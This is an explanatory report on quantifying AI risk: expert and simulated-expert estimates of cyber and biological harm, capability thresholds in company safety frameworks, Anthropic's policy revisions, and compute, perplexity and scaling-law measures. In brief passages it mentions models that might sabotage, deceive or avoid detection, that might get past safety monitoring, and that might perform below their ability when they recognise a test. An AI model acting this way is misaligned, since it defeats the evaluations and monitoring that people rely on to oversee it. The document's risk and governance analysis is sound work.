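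In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But at least part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages even where they expected little change.

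Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in places more than ten times as large, so the simulated experts' estimates for the eight scenarios without human estimates may be too low.

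The human estimates were also inconsistent. One person estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

These figures also describe inherent risk rather than residual risk, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

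### Estimates of biological risk

Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports, but biological attacks have been so rare that, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, biosecurity experts have to reason mostly about events that have never happened.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, collects forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. They estimated the overall chance directly, without building it up from steps. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams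 of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute also asked experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about 89 percent of the added risk. But an AI company can adopt only some of them itself, so it can't assume the whole reduction when it decides whether to release a model.

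*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a more detailed model, which covers only attackers who work alone or in very small groups. The model multiplies six parameters: the number of people with a relevant education, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make such a virus by ten percentage points and also helps with planning.

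The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows about elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were slightly lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Righetti also helped write the Forecasting Research Institute study, so the two similar results don't independently confirm each other.

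*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up by the institute's Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared some forecasts with an actual result. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, 77 experts and superforecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks. The median prediction was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. In the trial, 6.6 percent completed them without AI and 5.2 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 percent.

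The forecasters changed their estimates of the overall risk only slightly, with the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 falling from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said it would rise to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The completed trial can't show how much help newer AI models would give, and its tasks covered only part of what an attacker would need to do.

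The follow-up also casts doubt on the 2025 study's conditional estimates. The earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. By the time of the new survey, the institute had already reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so, yet the new group's initial estimate was 0.3 percent, even though it used a broader definition of an outbreak that included any causing $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were made up of different people, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers. But forecasters may find a test result more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened.

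### Objections to putting numbers on risk

The most common complaint about these estimates is that their precision is invented. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, which is too wide to settle whether a model meets a tolerance of 1 percent. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions even with similar risk models. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that researchers don't agree on a best method for AI.

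Splitting a scenario into steps may not help. A commenter on SaferAI's forum post about its work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, suggested showing experts the AI model and asking them directly how much damage it would do. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, whereas each expert imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. The commenter thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because if experts agree about the steps but not the total, the real uncertainty is in how the steps fit together, which the organisers have decided themselves. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two approaches on the same scenario, but it would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

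Treating dependent steps as independent can also cause large errors. In the accident example, suppose the human reviewer relies on the automated check and so misses everything it misses. The expected frequency of a serious loss is then 5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025 a year, five times the original figure. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. It still treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although an easier and more profitable attack would probably attract more people.

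A risk model also leaves out every scenario that nobody thought to include. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that were common in the past, and Murray and colleagues say that their nine scenarios can't be used to calculate the change in total cyber risk. Some attacks don't happen today, so there is no baseline to multiply. The models also handle rare, enormous losses poorly, because the experts estimate averages and find extremes hard to judge. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and to place each risk in a broad band. This covers more scenarios, but the *Methodology* warns that it can produce an overwhelming number of them.

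A fixed calculation also leaves out how attackers and defenders adapt. For example, companies improve their defences after heavy losses and can use AI to find flaws in their own software. The estimate is too low if it omits new kinds of attack and can be too high if it omits better defences, so it isn't a reliable minimum or maximum. Risk is even harder to estimate for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to them.

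Supporters of quantified risk reply that unquantified judgements rest on the same assumptions but hide them. A company that releases a model because it gives attackers "no significant help" has also assumed something about how many attackers there are, what they can already do and how well the safeguards work. Outsiders can challenge those assumptions only if the company writes them down. Numerical predictions are also much easier to disprove than a prediction of "significant" harm. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the assessors know they need to revise it.

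SaferAI's main precedent is the 1975 reactor study, which found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk of an accident than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events. The study drew intense criticism, and the US nuclear regulator rejected some of its findings in 1979, but it was useful for identifying weak points even though experts disputed its probabilities. SaferAI hopes to use its models in the same way, to show defenders which steps to protect first. For now, eight of its nine rankings of those steps depend on simulated experts.

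## Turning a tolerance into capability thresholds

A tolerance limits harm, but a developer can test only what its AI model does. The developer therefore works backwards through its risk model to find the ability that would push the risk over the limit. It then picks a test score that indicates this ability and decides which safeguards must be in place once an AI model reaches that score.

The invented attack, with four steps and 20 attempts a year, succeeds 0.02 times a year without AI, and the tolerance allows 0.01 more. If a model multiplies attackers' chances at each of the two hardest steps by *m*, the attack succeeds 0.02 × *m*² times a year. That reaches the limit of 0.03 when *m* is about 1.22, so the capability threshold is an increase of about 22 percent in attackers' chances at both steps.

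The developer can't measure *m* on real attackers, so it needs an indicator. It might run a trial with volunteers or question experts, then relate the results to a benchmark it can run cheaply on every new model. Suppose *m* is 1.22 for a model that scores 30 percent on the benchmark, 2 at 60 percent, and 3 at 80 percent.

The last step is to work out the safeguards. If they deny the model's help to a share *s* of attackers, the added risk stays within the tolerance as long as

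(1 − *s*) × 0.02 × (*m*² − 1) ≤ 0.01.

A model that scores 30 percent needs no safeguards. At 60 percent, the safeguards must stop at least 83 percent of attackers from getting help, and at 80 percent they must stop at least 94 percent. The developer's engineers can follow this rule without further risk calculations.

Campos and colleagues call the benchmark score a key risk indicator and the measure of safeguards a key control indicator. Control indicators can cover the security of the weights and also protections that apply while the model is in use, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. For misalignment, the control indicator may be the strength of the evidence that the model won't act against its developer's intentions.

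The weak point is the link between the indicators and the harm. If a score of 60 percent really corresponds to an *m* of 2.5, safeguards that stop 83 percent of attackers will leave 1.75 times the tolerated risk, even though the developer has followed its own rule exactly. A control indicator can also mislead, because attackers may do better against a filter than the testers did. The pairs also go out of date. If the number of attackers doubles, the same model needs stronger safeguards.

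### Enabling capabilities and acceptable deployment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar two-part structure in company frameworks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its report is better evidence of what the companies intend than of how well the structure works.

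An "enabling capability threshold" describes an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario that ends with a biological weapon. When a model reaches this threshold, the developer must investigate further, though harm won't necessarily follow. The developer then uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether it can release the model, or continue training it, with its safeguards in place.

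The second decision depends on both the model and how it is released. Meta assigns a model a moderate, high or critical risk level for a particular kind of deployment, such as a closed service, a limited release or published weights. The same model might therefore be acceptable as an online service but not as a download.

The Forum argues that this "if-then" structure suits risks that haven't materialised yet. A company doesn't have to build expensive protections years before it needs them, as long as it says in advance what would make it start building them.

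Companies describe the enabling capabilities in some detail, but their tests for acceptable deployment mostly restate the aim of reducing risk. Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risk, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Most published frameworks rely on the judgement of company staff rather than a measurable control indicator.

### Safety margins and early warnings

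A warning threshold set exactly at the dangerous level would be triggered too late, because tests can understate what a model can do, and a developer that has just discovered a dangerous ability may need months to build protections against it.

OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and prompts may later improve the same model's performance. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its automated tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and it decides in advance what score would be alarming. A low score helps to rule out the dangerous ability. If a model scores high, OpenAI considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as red teaming by experts, because the score alone doesn't prove that the model has the ability.

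Anthropic's 2023 policy defined the margin in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a dangerous ability would appear at an effective compute of *C*, Anthropic's tests had to trigger a warning by *C*/6. Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore have reached at most 4 × *C*/6, or two-thirds of *C*, by the next, so the warning would come before the dangerous ability appeared.

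This works only if the developer can predict how an ability grows with compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

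A developer can also get early warning by defining a lower level of the ability itself. Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its "critical capability levels", and it runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company added tracked tiers below some of its critical levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A lower tier gives the company something definite to report while a model is still short of the critical level. It can also justify moderate precautions, whereas a single threshold only separates models that need special protection from those that don't.

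A developer that adds a margin by lowering its alarm threshold from 60 to 40 percent on some benchmark will also restrict models that pose little danger, which affects legitimate biologists and security engineers as well as attackers. How wide the margin should be depends on how bad a missed alarm would be compared with a false one, which is again a question of risk tolerance.

### How three companies word their thresholds

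OpenAI has two sets of thresholds. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical capability. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's newer governance framework, written for regulators, uses three tiers. For cyber and biological risks, tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources do, although in cybersecurity it also includes models that give material technical help with known attack methods.

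The table gives the thresholds in shortened form. The Google DeepMind column follows the September 2025 version of the company's framework, which predates the tracked tiers. The Anthropic column follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026.

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | **High, tier 2:** removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical, tier 3:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | No separate threshold. |
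| Biological and chemical | **High, tier 2:** gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. **Critical, tier 3:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. **Novel weapons:** can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. |
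| AI research | **High:** has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | **Acceleration:** has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. **Automation:** can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automated research. |

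Google DeepMind's misuse levels come closest to a risk threshold because they refer to expected harm. That makes them harder to test than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which mainly describe who gets help and with what. But even these more concrete descriptions depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably hardened", so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached a threshold.

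The companies also disagree about what needs a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks but has one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold covers systems with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a set of tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive or avoid detection. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they cover the risks of AI self-improvement.

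The thresholds for AI research differ most. Anthropic's depends partly on whether the pace of progress doubles. In its policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which together make a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, so if progress sped up gradually, a company would cross Anthropic's threshold well before reaching that level. OpenAI's High level could come earlier than either.

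Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company expects the doubling. This gives some early warning, but the company must make a forecast and judge what caused the speed-up, since a larger staff or more chips could have the same effect.

### From fixed levels to version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In September 2023, Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level paired certain abilities with certain protections. If a model reached the abilities of the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's protections in place or pause.

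The company changed the policy as it learned how hard this was to carry out. Version 2.0, in October 2024, came with a review of the first year. Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

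In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research in two, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically speeding up progress. That May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to withstand, where the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 protections.

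By early 2026, the thresholds had become hard to apply. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but said that reaching that conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy that is no longer organised around the fixed levels. For each capability threshold, a table now lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, but doesn't specify how. It accepts that this flexibility creates a problem, because people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

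The gap between the two columns is small for known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and expects to keep meeting its recommendation to the industry. The gap is much wider for automated research, where the industry recommendation would require a developer to show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It would also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, examine its models for misalignment, and publish the results for outside review. These measures would all help, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will be enough.

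Version 3 also introduced public risk reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models, and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving the company's protections. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, though they are "not hard commitments". It says it will openly grade its progress and try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to meet it.

Later revisions were smaller. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect company directors, request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons.

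#### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say that it did. By Anthropic's own account, its previous policy committed it to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Such a promise is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before facing the situation it gave as its reason. In May 2025, the company had similarly relaxed a requirement shortly before it had to comply. If a developer can rewrite its thresholds as they become inconvenient, employees and governments can't rely on them when making plans.

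Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. The old promise was also less absolute than both the critics and Anthropic suggest. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic had to remain more cautious than the competitor and push for regulation. The company had also said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it published its changes.

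A modest plan that a company expects to carry out may be better than a strict one it expects to abandon. The strict version may have biased testing toward finding that models were below the thresholds, since finding that a model had crossed one could have forced a halt. Under version 3, Anthropic can acknowledge that a model is dangerous without having to stop work on it.

But the argument about competitors is persuasive only when rivals are close behind and less careful, so it justifies less than the rewrite allows. Anthropic partly recognises this. It has made some separate commitments to follow its industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also requires its board and the Trust to approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. These rules constrain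 Anthropic, but the company still judges whether their conditions are met. The critics are right that Anthropic gave up a commitment that outsiders could have held it to. But whether the change makes a catastrophe more likely depends mainly on what other developers would have done during a pause, which neither side can know.

### Training compute as a trigger

All the thresholds in the table require a threat model, but an AI model may become dangerous in a way nobody has thought of. Some laws and proposals therefore use a measure of general ability, or of the resources behind it, to decide when a model needs closer attention.

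The simplest threshold is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. Unlike a benchmark score, the figure won't be lower if the developer tests the model carelessly.

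However, compute is an input to a model, so measuring it misses improvements in how developers use it. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ would have missed these models, although one of 10²⁵ might still have caught many of them.

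On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the figure includes training after the initial phase, and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train powerful models on less hardware, more of them can do so without being detected. A reply noted that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

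Lawmakers could lower the limit every few years, but it would then cover many more developers, including some whose models are harmless. Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in about two years, so the limit would have to fall tenfold to keep covering models with that ability.

Training compute also doesn't show what a model has learned. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in that field than a much larger one trained on ordinary text. And a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, neither of which adds to training compute. Compute works best as a quick first filter for deciding which models need testing.

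### Limits based on text prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does register gains in efficiency. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text they haven't seen before. The measurement comes after pretraining, the first and largest phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

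*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*).

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, so *L* is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own test data, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Like the scheme of Campos and colleagues, the proposal pairs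 a risk indicator with a control indicator, but its risk indicator is general ability rather than a particular danger.

OpenAI also published results for 13 models on a fixed sample from its codebase, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current level in about four and a half years at the old rate, but in under eight months at the new one. The trend is less certain than these figures suggest because the sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts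 this but considers it possible.

#### Comparing companies

Loss per token is hard to compare across developers because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 130, its loss per token is 0.69, so it appears to have reached Pachocki's window even though it predicts text no better.

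Developers could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy. Developers would also need to use the same text. A public sample could leak into training data and make a model look better than it is, so someone all the companies trust would probably have to keep the sample secret.

#### What prediction scores miss

A more serious objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Kaplan made this point using OpenAI's own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5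 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. A rule against losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, and then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

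Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought companies could game the measure by making a model worse at predicting the test text while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that they could, but thought most other measures would be easier to game. He also agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

It is also unclear where the limit should be. Nobody has shown how much risk corresponds to a log-perplexity of 0.70, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer can roughly derive a threshold for hacking ability from a risk tolerance, but without this information it can't do the same for a prediction limit. Pachocki's proposal is closer to a decision to stop at an agreed point and check that monitoring has kept up. That could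 be worthwhile even if the point is somewhat arbitrary, but only if the companies agree beforehand on what would count as success.

### Combining general measures

Kaplan supports sharing data on loss but would replace a single limit with several measures. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants developers to score the finished model (for example, on the Epoch Capabilities Index), test whether it can get past safety monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models the public can't use.

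A benchmark index would capture the gains from reinforcement learning. But a company can calculate a finished model's score only after training, when some of the risks have already begun. An index that averages many benchmarks can also hide an unusual strength in one dangerous field. And a model that recognises a test might perform below its ability, which would distort both the index and the tests of monitoring.

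Measures of research speed concern the process that produces new models, so they don't depend on the abilities of any single model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's records for all of these, or on auditors with access to those records. The share of research that AI performs is also hard to determine when people and models work on the same code.

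Some proposals avoid measuring capability. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, or compulsory delays before a company uses a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for their own AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, citing concerns about AI improving itself. A fixed delay is easy to check and gives testers time to work, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models. When the delay ends, the developer still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to use.

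## Predicting a model's capabilities from smaller training runs

To find out early whether a planned model is likely to cross a capability threshold, a developer can train a series of much smaller models with the same design, data mix and training method. It fits a curve to how they improve with size and extends the curve to the planned model. The curve usually describes average loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Working out what a model with that loss will be able to do is much harder.

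### The scaling law

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

*L* is the average loss on text the model hasn't seen, *N* is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is a floor on the loss, because even the best possible model can't predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to its limited data. The developer finds *E*, *A*, *B* and the exponents *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to the losses of its small models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the training compute is *C* = 6*ND*.

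Suppose a developer trains three models, each ten times as large as the last and trained on ten times as much data.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 (measured) |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 (measured) |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.1 (measured) |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 (predicted) |

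The loss fell by 0.8 and then by 0.4. This fits exponents of about 0.3, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, so each tenfold increase halves both shrinking terms. The next drop should therefore be 0.2, to a loss of 1.9 for the planned model, and later losses would approach a floor of 1.7. The three small runs together take about 1 percent of the planned model's compute. A real developer would train many more models and vary size and data separately to tell the two terms apart.

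Small errors grow when the developer extends the curve. If it had trained the third model badly and measured a loss of 2.15 instead of 2.10, the same calculation would predict a loss of about 2.0 for the planned model, doubling the error.

Small models are easy to train badly. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step) per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

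Extrapolating from small training runs once misled much of the field. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data, so they trained early language models on too little text. A 2022 study found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Researchers later traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as which parameters to count.

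### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula in which loss depends only on compute:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *K*/*C*ʳ,

where *K* and *r* are again fitted constants. The small models had at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss on a sample of the company's own code came out very close.

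OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It fitted a curve to the logarithm of the pass rate for models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 percent, so slow early progress is easier to see. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

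OpenAI could fit the curve only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, so a curve could not be fitted in the same way to a dangerous ability that small models lack altogether. OpenAI also reported a task, about judging past decisions without hindsight, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

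Loss forecasts have stayed accurate since. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one model in an openly published series, reports a preregistered forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the full run. In the worked example, an error of 0.2 percent would be about 0.004, far smaller than the drop of 0.2 between the last two models.

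### From loss to performance on a task

Loss is averaged over a huge variety of text, and very little of that text tests whether a model can, for example, find a flaw in a server's software. A model could become much better at finding such flaws while its average loss barely changed.

Developers therefore often forecast in two stages. They first predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a particular test, using the same kind of curve as for average loss. They then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, which they fit to models they have already tested. Meta used this method for Llama 3, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). If *u* is the loss on the correct answers, the second stage can take the form

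score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(*s*(*u* − *m*))).

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *m* is the loss at which the model's score is halfway between *g* and a perfect score, and *s* sets how steep the curve is.

On a test with four choices per question, *g* is 25 percent. If *m* is 1.0 and *s* is 10, the score rises from 26 to 34, 63 and 91 percent as the loss falls from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. A developer whose small models all had losses above 1.4 would see scores of 25 or 26 percent. It could predict the large model's loss accurately and still not know where the steep part of the curve begins.

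The method can work well when the small models' scores have already started to rise with scale and the developer averages over many tests. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate S-curve to each of 17 tasks and combines them to predict a model's score on a broader benchmark. The predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. But errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average, and a risk assessor usually cares about one specific ability.

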